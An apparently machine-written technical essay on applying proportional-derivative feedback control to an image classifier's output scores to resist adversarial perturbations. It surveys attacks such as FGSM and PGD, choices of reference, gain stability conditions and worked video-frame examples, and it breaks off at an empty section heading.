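# Using a PD feedback controller on a classifier's outputs to resist adversarial perturbations: the idea, the evidence and its limits

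## What a PD controller does and what a classifier gives it to work on

A proportional-derivative (PD) controller corrects a running system according to how far some quantity is from its target value and how fast that gap is changing. Engineers use PD controllers, and others in the larger PID family, to hold speeds, positions and temperatures at the values they want. A neural classifier is a trained program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. An attacker can make it choose the wrong class by changing the input so slightly that a person would not notice. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to counteract such attacks at run time with feedback control, without changing the trained classifier.

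One version of the idea applies a PD controller to the classifier's outputs, the scores it uses to pick its answer. No published experiment appears to have tested exactly that. The PD designs with test results act on hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output. *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used such a controller in all its experiments, on language models that classify pairs of sentences. *PIDformer* (2024) builds similar terms into the hidden layers of a transformer, the network design behind most language models. These results apply to a controller on the outputs only by analogy.

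### Feedback and the three terms

*Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) uses cruise control as an example of feedback. The controller compares the car's speed with the speed the driver has set and opens the throttle according to the difference. When the road starts to climb, the car slows, the difference grows and the throttle opens further, although the controller has no information about the hill. Open-loop control instead follows a throttle plan made in advance, so the car slows on every hill the plan left out. Bernhardsson notes that feedback can make a stable system unstable and that it passes the sensor's noise into the system.

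A University of Illinois lecture sets out the terms control engineers use for these parts. The plant is the system under control (the car), the sensor measures the quantity of interest (the speed), and the actuator acts on the plant (the throttle). The set speed is the reference, r, and the slope of the road is a disturbance. Subtracting the measured value y from the reference gives the error signal, e = r − y.

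Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, give the full PID controller as a sum of three terms, where u is the correction:

u(t) = Kp e(t) + Ki ∫ e(τ) dτ + Kd de(t)/dt

The proportional term multiplies the present error by a gain, Kp. On its own, it usually leaves the output short of the reference, because it produces a correction only while some error remains. In one of Åström and Murray's examples, a gain of 1 leaves half of the requested change undone, a gain of 2 leaves a third and a gain of 5 about a sixth. Raising the gain further makes the system oscillate, and at a gain of 8 it becomes unstable. The integral term removes the remaining error by adding up past errors until the correction is large enough.

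A PD controller combines a proportional term with a derivative term and has no integral term (Ki = 0). Åström and Murray rewrite the PD rule as Kp (e + Td de/dt), with Td = Kd/Kp, where the bracket is a straight-line prediction of the error Td seconds ahead. The controller therefore corrects less when the error is already shrinking fast, which damps oscillation. Once the error stops changing, the derivative term is zero, so a PD controller leaves the same residual error as a purely proportional one. The derivative term also reacts to noise, because small, rapid fluctuations in the measurement have a large rate of change. Industry uses the derivative term sparingly. In a survey of boiler-turbine units in Guangdong that Åström and Murray cite, 94.4% of controllers were PI and 3.7% were PID.

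A computer takes its measurements in steps, so the rate of change becomes a difference between two successive errors:

u_k = Kp e_k + Kd (e_k − e_(k−1))

Kd already accounts for the length of the time step. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Proportional and derivative control* expresses the same rule as β + γ(1 − R), where R means "delay by one step". With Kp = 0.5, Kd = 0.2 and a present error of 4, the correction is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 if the previous error was 5, and 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 if it was 3.

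The MIT chapter gives the example of a motor that must turn a rod to a given angle. With the best proportional gain alone, a deviation shrinks by about half at each step. With a proportional gain of 8/27 and a derivative gain of 1/27, it shrinks by about two thirds. The chapter advises against using derivative control alone, which it calls too fragile. One reason is that, under the formula, a large but constant error would produce no correction. The rule also needs a previous error, which doesn't exist at the first step, so the designer must either invent a starting value or use only the proportional term.

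### From an input to a label

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the standard test set CIFAR-10, has 3,072 of them. The network passes this list through its layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and the last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, describe the usual next step, the softmax function, which turns logits q into probabilities:

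p_i = exp(q_i) / Σ_j exp(q_j)

The label is the class with the highest score. Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4.0 for cat, 3.2 for dog and 0.5 for truck. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 68%, 30% and 2%, so the label is "cat".

The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, here 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8. The classifier is right when the margin is positive, so an attacker who wants any wrong answer tries to push it below zero. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, use a slightly different margin, with the predicted class in place of the true one. This version can be computed without knowing the true class, but it is never negative, even when the classifier is wrong.

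If the outputs never change by more than L times the size of a change in the input, then no input change smaller than the margin divided by 2L can alter the label. With a margin of 0.8 and L = 1, the label is safe against any change of Euclidean length below 0.4. Ordinary networks do not have a small L, and attackers exploit this.

### How an attacker finds a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to an input x, chosen so that the classifier gets x + δ wrong. Its size must be limited, because otherwise the attacker could replace the input with a picture of something else. The most common limit, called an ℓ∞ bound, caps the largest change to any single number in the input. A bound of 8/255 means that each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. Another common choice, the ℓ2 bound, limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

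*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) helped explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input changes by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n. For 3,072 inputs, weights of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the rise is about 0.96, enough to overcome the cat's margin of 0.8. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

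Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. The attacker computes how the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, responds to each input number, and moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε sign(∇_x L(x, y))

Here y is the true label. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

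Projected gradient descent (PGD), which is unrelated to PD control, repeats the move in smaller steps. If a step takes the image outside the allowed bound, PGD brings it back inside before the next one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to find much worse perturbations. This evidence comes from experiments on small images and covers only attackers who can follow a useful gradient.

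### Clean and robust accuracy

A defended classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy has to be reported with the attack because it varies from one attack to another. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), one defended network scores 86.36% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 60.44% under FGSM, 52.70% under 20 steps of PGD and 51.07% under 100 steps. Even a 100-step PGD test can overestimate robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports an ImageNet classifier whose accuracy falls from 48.4% under 100-step PGD to 42.4% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with the same bound of 4/255.

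*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 classifiers trained on adversarial examples. The most robust of them on CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8/255, reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The averages over 98 such models are 87.49% and 53.44%. The best undefended classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right, about six points more than the most robust one. A run-time controller is appealing partly because it might reduce clean accuracy by less.

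### Where the control loop fits, and where it does not

Most parts of a control loop have an obvious counterpart in a classifier.

| Part of the loop | Cruise control | Classifier under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The car | The trained network |
| Measured value | Speed | The output scores, or the values in a hidden layer |
| Disturbance | Slope of the road | The adversarial perturbation |
| Actuator | Throttle | The operation that adds the correction |
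| Reference | Speed set by the driver | Unknown: the scores the clean input would have given |
| Time | Seconds | None, for a single image |

The comparison is imperfect because an attacker may take the controller into account when choosing a perturbation, whereas a hill's slope doesn't depend on the cruise control. This difference matters later. The last two rows show a more immediate problem, since a PD controller can't compute an error signal without a reference or a derivative without time.

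The correct label isn't available at run time, so Chen and colleagues set to zero the part of their objective that would compare the final output with it. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control* (2021), an earlier hidden-layer method, omits the same comparison for the same reason. The attacker usually knows the true label, which is the y in the FGSM formula. Without the true label, a designer has to find a substitute reference, which the perturbation may already have affected. In *PIDformer*, for example, the reference is a scaled copy of values from the network's own starting state, and those values change when the input does.

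A single image also gives only one set of scores, and so only one error. There is no earlier error e_(k−1) to subtract from e_k, so the PD rule reduces to a proportional one. There are three ways to obtain a sequence of errors.

The layers of the network can serve as time steps. In a residual network, a common design, each layer adds a modest change to the previous layer's output. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues show that this has the same form as a step-by-step numerical solution of a differential equation. Chen and colleagues use layers as time steps, applying their derivative term to the difference between the hidden states of two successive layers.

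The controller can also compute the derivative term across repeated passes over one input. The classifier runs, the controller makes a correction, and the classifier runs again. An ordinary classifier returns the same scores each time it receives the same image, so there is a change to measure only if the correction alters what the next pass starts from or carries over to its result.

In a stream such as video, inputs arrive in real time. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) defines robustness over the sequence of inputs and decisions that a classifier meets at run time, though it covers monitoring and contains no controller. Scores in a stream also change quickly when the scene does, which is a problem for a PD rule. A car driving into the frame and an attack that starts between two frames can both make the scores jump, and the derivative term responds to either.

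The designer must also decide where to apply the correction. It can be applied to the input, as in *Adversarial Training Using Feedback Loops* (2023), where the output layer serves as the sensor. A second trained network, with no PD law in it, estimates the perturbation from the classifier's output, and the loop subtracts that estimate from the input. This is difficult because on CIFAR-10 the controller would have to infer 3,072 numbers from ten.

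Corrections to hidden layers are made before the network computes its final scores and can use far more information than those scores provide. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) describes the 2021 closed-loop method as adding offsets to the values in intermediate layers, on the assumption that the damage from a perturbation grows from layer to layer. Such corrections require access to the network's internals.

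The output scores are the easiest place to apply a controller, because there are few of them and the controller would not need access to the classifier's inner workings. Researchers have built defenses that adjust these scores, but without a PD law. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) trains a small network to turn the scores of attacked images back into clean ones. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply the scores by a random factor to mislead attackers who learn by querying the model. This scaling does not change the predicted label, so it cannot correct a wrong answer. A standard classifier produces only one set of scores per pass, so a PD controller on the scores would have to take its time steps from repeated passes or from a stream of inputs.

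## Choosing what the output should be corrected towards

The clean input's scores are unknown at run time, so the designer must first choose something else to use as the reference. This is the hardest decision in the design, and well-chosen gains rarely make up for a bad reference.

### Why the reference sets the limit

Let z be the classifier's scores and r the reference. A proportional correction with gain Kp changes the scores to

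z + Kp (r − z) = (1 − Kp) z + Kp r

With Kp between 0 and 1, the result is a blend of the two.

If the controller drives the error to zero, the corrected scores equal the reference, so the predicted label is whichever class the reference ranks highest. The corrected system therefore has the same clean and robust accuracy as its reference. This is a deduction, not an experimental finding. Adding a derivative term changes how the scores approach the reference but not their final values.

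A partial correction may not restore the original label. Suppose an attack changes the scores of the cat photograph from 4.0, 3.2 and 0.5 (for cat, dog and truck) to 3.0, 4.2 and 0.6. Cat's margin over dog falls from 0.8 to −1.2. Even if the reference were the clean scores, the gain would have to exceed 0.6 to change the label back to "cat". If the reference also ranks dog above cat, no gain between 0 and 1 can put cat first.

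A blend can still be more accurate than both of its parts when they make different mistakes. For an image of a cat, one part might score "cat", "dog" and "truck" at 4, 0 and 5, which gives "truck", and the other might score them at 4, 5 and 0, which gives "dog". Their average is 4, 2.5 and 2.5, which correctly gives "cat". The strict limit therefore applies only to a controller that removes the whole error.

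### A running average of earlier predictions

In a video stream, the reference can be an average of the scores from recent frames. This assumes that the true class has not changed and that most of those frames were clean. If a cat sits in front of the camera and an attack perturbs one frame, "cat" still has the highest average score, so the controller corrects the output towards "cat".

An attacker can corrupt the average only by continuing the attack until wrong scores dominate it, or by starting before the cat appears, so that there are no clean scores to average. Sustained attacks on video are feasible. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) describes a repeating flicker that works whichever frame comes first and fooled a video classifier 83% of the time. That classifier had no controller, so the figure doesn't measure how well an average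 would resist the attack.

The designer must also decide whether to average the raw or the corrected scores. Raw scores carry the full effect of an attack into the average. Using corrected scores slows that effect, but errors in the average also take longer to fade.

On clean inputs, the average is wrong whenever the class changes. If a dog replaces the cat, the controller pushes the first frames of the dog towards "cat". Traffic-sign recognition has a related problem. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly store a detected sign until the car has passed it. The paper proves that this makes hiding a real sign at least as hard as making a false one appear, because a real sign must be hidden before the system detects it, whereas a false sign only has to be detected briefly to be stored. These systems store detections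 rather than average scores, but a running average would also favour whichever class entered it first, whether or not that class was correct.

### The prediction of a second model

The reference can come from another classifier, usually one trained on adversarial examples. This assumes that the second model withstands attacks that defeat the first. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, combine the probabilities g of an accurate standard model with the probabilities h of a robust one:

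(1 − α) g + α h

They don't present this as a controller, but it has the form of one proportional step from g towards h, with gain α.

The mixture uses probabilities because an attacker can't push a probability above 1, while a logit has no upper limit. Giving the robust model enough weight can therefore outweigh any attack on the standard model. Let α be the robust model's weight. In the worst case, the attack makes the standard model completely certain of a wrong class, which puts the true class behind by 1 − α. The robust model adds α times its lead, which is its probability for the true class minus its probability for the wrong one. The true class stays ahead if that lead is larger than (1 − α)/α. This threshold is 1 at α = 0.5, which would require the robust model to be completely certain, about 0.67 at α = 0.6, and 0.25 at α = 0.8.

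Bai and colleagues prove that if the robust model keeps this lead under every perturbation up to a given size, the mixture gives the robust model's label for all of them. The guarantee holds even when that label is wrong, so the mixture can repeat the robust model's mistakes. *MixedNUTS* (2024), a later method, also mixes probabilities and keeps α between 0.5 and 1.

To corrupt this reference, an attacker has to fool the robust model or at least lower its confidence. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack on the whole mixture, with a bound of 8/255, rose from near zero to more than 30% around α = 0.5, which was about two thirds of the robust model's accuracy under attack.

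The robust model is also wrong on more clean inputs, and a full correction would reproduce all of those errors. A partial correction can avoid some of them, because the robust model tends to have low confidence when it is wrong. In the same experiments, its top class led the runner-up by 0.43 on average for clean images it misclassified, while the standard model's average lead was 0.98 for clean images it classified correctly. If the two models rank the same two classes in opposite order with these leads, then at α = 0.6 the standard model contributes 0.4 × 0.98 ≈ 0.39 and the robust model 0.6 × 0.43 ≈ 0.26, so the standard model's correct answer wins. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) therefore recommends the most accurate standard model available, since it allows a larger α for the same clean accuracy.

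### The prediction for a cleaned copy of the input

The controller can also run the same classifier on a cleaned copy of the image and use those scores as the reference. This assumes that cleaning removes the perturbation but keeps the features that distinguish the classes. To corrupt the reference, an attacker needs a perturbation that survives the cleaning or misdirects it.

Xuan, Zhu and Li (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update*, remove perturbations from images with an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild images from a compressed description. They acknowledge that a known type of attack on run-time defenses can stop the autoencoder from recovering the clean image. The method also lowered a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on clean images from 93.85% to 79.34%, partly because the autoencoder blurs them.

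When their method flags a possible attack, it picks the class whose score rises most from the original image to the cleaned copy, rather than simply using the cleaned copy's label. This rise is the error signal, r − z. A proportional controller would pick the same class if its gain were large enough to make the original scores negligible next to the correction.

Such a controller overshoots its reference, which can make it more robust than the reference. Xuan and colleagues observed that 99.69% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 lowered the true class's score more than any other class's. Cleaning may reverse much of that drop without making the true class's score the highest again. In a small trial with a simpler cleaning network, choosing the class whose score rose most after cleaning gave the right label for 70% of images under 20-step PGD, compared with 18% for choosing the class with the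 highest cleaned score. This rule fails on clean images, where the change in scores, r − z, reflects only the side effects of cleaning, so the method needs a detector to decide when to apply it.

### Typical scores for each class

A simpler option is to average the scores of the training images in each class and store the results. For example, the average scores for cat, dog and truck might be 5, 2 and 0 on images of cats, and 2, 5 and 0 on images of dogs. Correcting towards these averages assumes that images of a class have similar scores, and that the controller can tell which average to use. The correct choice depends on the true label, which the controller doesn't have.

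If the controller uses the average for the predicted class, it can never change the label, because the scores and the reference both rank that class first. Accuracy therefore stays the same on both clean and attacked inputs. If it uses the nearest average, the attacked cat with scores of 3.0, 4.2 and 0.6 is at a distance of 1.4 from the dog average and 3.0 from the cat average, so the controller pushes the image further towards "dog". With less symmetrical averages, an unusual clean image can also be nearer to another class's average than to its own, even if the classifier labels it correctly.

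An informed attacker can target a stored average directly. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, did this on CIFAR-10 by searching for perturbations of at most 8/255 that bring the scores as close as possible to the average for a chosen wrong class. A controller using that average would measure almost no error and make almost no correction.

They tested the attack on detectors, not controllers. One detector added noise to each image and checked how the scores changed. At most noise levels it had caught over 96% of ordinary attacks, but it caught no more than 2.2% of the images made with this attack, even with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

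### A fixed safety target

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025), a position paper on control theory and AI alignment, sketches a safety layer that makes small edits to a language model's logits. The edits keep a measure such as a toxicity score near a target set by policy, and larger edits carry a higher penalty. This is a toy model, and the paper does not test it experimentally.

A fixed target works only if one value is acceptable for every input, which is reasonable for toxicity but not for class labels. If a controller moved every image's scores to "cat", perturbations couldn't change the label, but the label would no longer depend on the image. An attacker can't change a fixed target by perturbing the input, but can still corrupt the measurement. If harmful text gets a low toxicity score, there is no measured error for the controller to correct.

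For a classifier, a more sensible target is a safe fallback, such as giving no label and passing the image to a person. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) gives a theoretical reason for letting a classifier abstain. In its model, an attacker can shift an image's features, the network's internal description of it, along a random direction. If the classifier must always give a label, then for nearly every example in at least one class, a shift of the right size changes the label at least about half the time. The proof requires the classifier to label every possible set of features, but a classifier that can abstain may leave the gaps between classes unlabelled.

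Using the fallback is a mistake on any clean input that the classifier would have labelled correctly, so the controller needs a rule for when to use it. An attacker could also trigger the fallback to overload the people who check the images.

### What the current scores cannot reveal

With stored averages or a fixed target, the controller has only the current scores to go on. This limits it however cleverly the designer chooses the rule. The argument is again a deduction, and three inputs are enough to illustrate it:

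| Input | Cat score | Dog score | Truck score | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat, clean | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 | Cat |
| The same photograph, attacked | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | Cat |
| Photograph of a dog, clean | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | Dog |

1. A controller without memory that sees only the current scores must produce the same output whenever those scores are the same.
2. The attacked cat and the clean dog have the same scores, so they get the same corrected scores and the same label.
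3. Their true classes differ, so that label is wrong for at least one of them.
4. If the controller changes the label to "cat", it corrects the attacked photograph and breaks the clean one. If it leaves the label as "dog", the attack succeeds.

Randomizing the controller's answer doesn't help. If it answers "cat" with probability p, it is right about the cat with probability p and about the dog with probability at most 1 − p, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

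Repeating the correction doesn't help either. If each step uses only the scores from the previous step, the final result depends only on the initial scores. A PD rule can compute a derivative from these successive scores, but the derivative contains no new information about the image.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, prove a more general version for any fixed part of a network. Two examples from different classes conflict if an attacker can perturb both so that they have the same features. No classifier that uses those features can then classify both correctly under attack.

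A correction can still raise accuracy overall. If 70 of every 100 images with the scores in the table were attacked cats and 30 were clean dogs, changing the label to "cat" would fix 70 answers and break 30. With the proportions reversed, it would lower accuracy. The attacker influences those proportions, so the designer can't rely on the ones in the training data.

The argument's practical importance depends on how often attacked and clean images have the same scores. Ordinary attacks often produce unusual scores, which is why the method in *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* could recover many labels from the scores alone. It still lowered one ImageNet classifier's accuracy on clean images from 76.13% to 73.85%, because it treated some of them as attacked. The paper describes these cases as unrecoverable without extra information. The attack by Hosseini and colleagues suggests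 that an informed attacker can make shared scores much more common.

Different images can even have exactly the same scores. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network they could run backwards. They took the 1,000 class scores from one image and the rest of the network's final values from another, then computed the image that would produce this combination. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. This shows that the scores discard much of an image's visible content. It doesn't show that a small perturbation can always produce an exact match, because they put no limit on the size of the change.

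### Ways around the limit

A controller with memory can treat identical scores differently depending on the frames before them. If the previous frames were scored as a cat, a sudden change to 3.0, 4.2 and 0.6 is more suspicious than the same scores after a long run of dog frames. In a stream, the derivative term provides one step of memory because it compares the current error with the previous one. Memory doesn't help if the attacker can make the whole history match, for instance by attacking from the first frame.

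Scoring the input again, after cleaning it or with another model, also adds information. The attacked cat and the clean dog may have equal scores the first time but different scores the second. An attacker then has to match both sets of scores, which is harder but may still be possible. The detectors that Hosseini and colleagues defeated used the original image's scores and its average scores under added noise, and the attack imitated both.

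Hidden layers contain details that the final scores leave out, so a controller that uses these details can distinguish some images with equal scores. Chen and colleagues learn their references from hidden-layer values. Moving to an earlier layer can remove conflicts and never adds any, because two inputs with the same values at one layer have the same values at every later one. But some conflicts may remain. In two-class experiments on small images, Bhagoji and colleagues found that layers that reduce the number of values, or set negative values to zero, can already make the features much less robust. If the controller has access to the image itself, the only conflicts left are between images that the attacker can turn into the same picture.

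## Setting the gains

In most control problems the designer trusts the reference, so good gains bring the output to it quickly without oscillating. A classifier's reference may be wrong, so the gains also have to set how much weight it gets relative to the classifier's own scores. A stability calculation can rule out some gains, but it can't determine how much weight the reference should get.

### When the error dies out

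The simplest loop applies the PD rule repeatedly to one number, such as the score of a single class, with a fixed reference r. Each step starts from the value that the previous correction produced:

z_(k+1) = z_k + Kp e_k + Kd (e_k − e_(k−1))

Subtracting both sides from r gives the next error in terms of the last two:

e_(k+1) = (1 − Kp − Kd) e_k + Kd e_(k−1)

To find out whether the error dies out, suppose that it changes by the same factor λ at every step. Putting e_k = λ^k into the equation gives

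λ² − (1 − Kp − Kd) λ − Kd = 0

This equation has two roots, and the error is in general a mixture of their powers. Monje, Copaci and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Systems*, point out that the powers of a number shrink to zero only if its size is below 1, so both roots must meet that condition. LibreTexts' *Stability of Sampled-Data Systems* gives a test that avoids solving for them. The roots of λ² + a₁λ + a₂ both have size below 1 when 1 + a₁ + a₂ > 0, 1 − a₁ + a₂ > 0 and |a₂| < 1. Here a₁ = −(1 − Kp − Kd) and a₂ = −Kd, so the conditions become:

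- Kp > 0
- Kp + 2Kd < 2
- −1 < Kd < 1

The first condition rules out derivative control alone, which can't remove a constant error. If Kp + 2Kd equals 2, the error can flip between positive and negative forever without shrinking. Kd counts double because an error that flips sign at every step changes by twice its size each time. The limit on Kd matters only for negative values, because the other two conditions already keep it below 1. With no derivative term, Kp must be below 2, which is the critical gain that Monje and colleagues derive for the same loop under proportional control.

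With Kp = 0.5 and Kd = 0.2, each new error is 0.3 times the current error plus 0.2 times the previous one. If the current and previous errors are both 4, the error runs 4, 2, 1.4, 0.82. With Kp = 1.5 and Kd = 0.3, Kp + 2Kd is 2.1, just over the limit, and the error runs 4, −2, 2.8, −2.84, 3.11. With Kp = 1.5 and no derivative term, it runs 4, −2, 1, −0.5.

### What the derivative term adds to this loop

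With Kp = 0.5 and no derivative term, the error would shrink faster, from 4 to 2, 1 and then 0.5. In this loop, a positive Kd always slows the eventual convergence. Because the reference is fixed, the change in the error is the last correction with its sign reversed, so the derivative term subtracts a fraction of the last correction from the next one. This damping isn't useful here, since Kp = 1 with no derivative term removes the whole error in one step.

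Derivative action is more useful when the system responds late or has momentum. In the motor example from MIT OpenCourseWare, where a derivative term sped up convergence, the sensor reports the angle one step late. Another motor in the same chapter has maximum inertia, and no proportional gain can stabilize it, but a suitable PD controller shrinks its deviations by about a third per step in the long run. A classifier's scores have no inertia, and a controller can read them as soon as the network has computed them.

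An integral term can also create a need for damping. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, applied P, PI and PID controllers to the hidden layers of language models. Proportional control left a residual error, adding an integral term removed the error but caused overshoot, and adding a derivative term reduced the overshoot. Small derivative gains of 0.01 to 0.05 suppressed the instability that large integral gains caused. This benefit doesn't carry over directly to a PD controller, which has no integral term.

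*From Open Loop to Closed Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, because its controller makes repeated passes through a network with no memory between passes. The controller compares each generated image with a reference and adjusts the image generator's input before the next pass. In a test of reproducing a person's face, using 50 samples, proportional control raised the similarity score from 0.629 to 0.694. Adding a derivative term raised the score only to 0.695 and reduced the number of passes needed to achieve 95% of the improvement from 5.58 to 5.52. The derivative gains were small, between 0.005 and 0.01, so the test doesn't show what larger ones would do.

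They also set the error before the first pass to zero, so the derivative term acts as extra proportional gain on the first step. In the example above, if the previous error were 0 instead of 4, the first correction would reduce the error from 4 to 1.2, not 2.

### When the loop is less simple

In the simplest loop, the error falls to zero because each step keeps all the earlier corrections, which add up much as they would under integral control. If the controller instead adds each new correction to the original scores, a PD rule leaves a residual error. For example, with Kp = 0.5 and no derivative term, an initial error of 4 goes to 2, then 3, then 2.5, and settles at about 2.67. Stability also requires Kp + 2Kd to be below 1, compared with 2 in the simplest loop.

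A correction applied to the input or a hidden layer changes size as it passes through the network to the scores. If the network multiplies every correction by g, the stability condition becomes g (Kp + 2Kd) < 2. Gains of 0.5 and 0.2 are then stable only while g is below about 2.2. A real network's response varies from image to image and doesn't reduce to a single number, so gains that work for one image may cause oscillation for another. A controller that acts directly on the scores avoids this problem.

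Engineers often find gains by experiment. Åström and Murray describe a method, published by Ziegler and Nichols in the 1940s, in which the engineer raises the proportional gain until the system oscillates steadily, then uses half that gain for a proportional controller. In the simplest loop, oscillation starts at a gain of 2, so the rule gives Kp = 1, which removes the error in one step. For a classifier, that would mean replacing its scores with the reference. Åström and Murray also warn that the method uses too little information about the system and produces loops that lack robustness. Zhao and colleagues chose their gains by hand and list this as a limitation.

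### One attacked frame in a video

The derivative term has a more natural role in a video stream, because the errors come from successive frames. Suppose a camera is filming a cat and the classifier has only two classes, cat and dog. The controller tracks the cat score minus the dog score, and the label is "cat" when this difference is positive. The difference is the margin as long as the animal is a cat.

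Clean frames have a margin of +2. The reference also starts at 2, so the previous error is 0. The controller corrects each frame once, then updates the reference to 0.8 times its old value plus 0.2 times the raw margin. With Kp = 0.5 and Kd = 0.2, an attack that pushes one frame to −3 has the following effects:

| Frame | Reference | Raw margin | Error | Proportional term | Derivative term | Corrected margin |
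|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacked frame | 2.0 | −3 | 5 | +2.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Next frame, if the attack continues | 1.0 | −3 | 4 | +2.0 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Next frame, if the attack has stopped | 1.0 | +2 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The controller corrects the label of the first attacked frame. If the attack continues, the second frame is misclassified as "dog". The reference has moved towards the attacked value, and the derivative term works against the correction because the error is shrinking.

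Suppose there is no attack and a dog has really replaced the cat. The raw difference is again −3, and the controller again changes it to +0.5, so it labels the first frame of the dog "cat". The second frame comes out at −1.2 and is correctly labelled "dog". The error lasts one frame, as long as the protection against the attack. The controller receives the same values in both cases, so any gains that preserve the correct label "cat" for longer under attack also delay the recognition of a real dog.

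Other gains give different results:

| Kp | Kd | First frame at −3 | Next frame, if back at +2 | Next frame, if still at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | +0.5 | +1.3 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | +1.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

Raising Kp protects better against both brief and sustained attacks, but makes the controller slower to respond to a real change. At Kp = 0.9, the controller resists the attack for two frames but also misclassifies a new dog as a cat for two frames. At Kp = 1, it ignores the current frame and outputs the reference, which takes three frames to change sign.

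Raising Kd strengthens the response to the first frame without prolonging the clean error. On that frame, the previous error is 0, so only the sum Kp + Kd matters, and Kp = 0.5 with Kd = 0.4 gives the same result as Kp = 0.9 alone. But if the raw value is still −3 on the next frame, the derivative term is almost zero, so the controller lets a real change through after one frame instead of two.

When the attack stops, the error drops from 5 to −1, and with Kd = 0.4 the derivative term lowers the next clean frame's margin by 2.4. The corrected margin is −0.9, so the controller misclassifies a cat that the classifier had recognized correctly. An attacker who knew this could perturb one frame to cause a misclassification on the next.

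The stability conditions don't apply to this example because the controller never reuses its corrected margins. Updating the reference with corrected margins instead of raw ones would create a feedback loop. At Kp = 1 with no derivative term, the reference would never move, and the controller would keep outputting "cat" no matter how long the dog stayed.

### Why the derivative term amplifies noise

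The derivative term can respond more strongly to meaningless flicker than to a useful trend, because it acts only on the change from one frame to the next. A margin that falls by 0.1 per frame falls by 2 over 20 frames, but the derivative term acts on only 0.1 at a time. A margin that alternates between 0.1 above and 0.1 below its average has no overall trend, but it changes by 0.2 every frame.

Raising Kd can also pass more of the reference's noise to the output. Suppose the reference comes from a randomized cleaning method whose random errors are independent from frame to frame, with a standard deviation of 1. With Kp = 0.5 alone, these errors add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the corrected margin. Adding Kd = 0.2 raises this to about 0.73, and Kd = 0.4 raises it to about 0.98, nearly double the amount with Kp alone.

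When the noise is in the classifier's own scores, however, a moderate derivative gain cancels part of the fluctuation in the current frame but also carries over Kd times the fluctuation from the previous frame. This carry-over causes most of the damage to the clean frame in the video example.

Åström and Murray note that prediction helps mainly in systems that allow large gains, typically temperature control, where sensors have little noise. An earlier edition of their book, hosted by MIT, recommends filtering the derivative. In the video example, a filter with a time constant of one frame would add half of the new derivative term to half of the previous one. With Kd = 0.4, the output is then +0.5 on the attacked frame and +0.8 on the next clean frame. Without the filter, Kd = 0.2 gives the same +0.5 on the attacked frame but only +0.3 on the clean one.

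A sudden change in the reference also causes a spike. The usual remedy is to calculate the derivative from the measured output alone. This would help if, for example, the reference came from a second model that abruptly changed its prediction. It helps less in the video example, because most of the jump comes from the raw margin. With Kd = 0.4, the clean frame after the attack still comes out at −0.5.

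### Limiting the size of the correction

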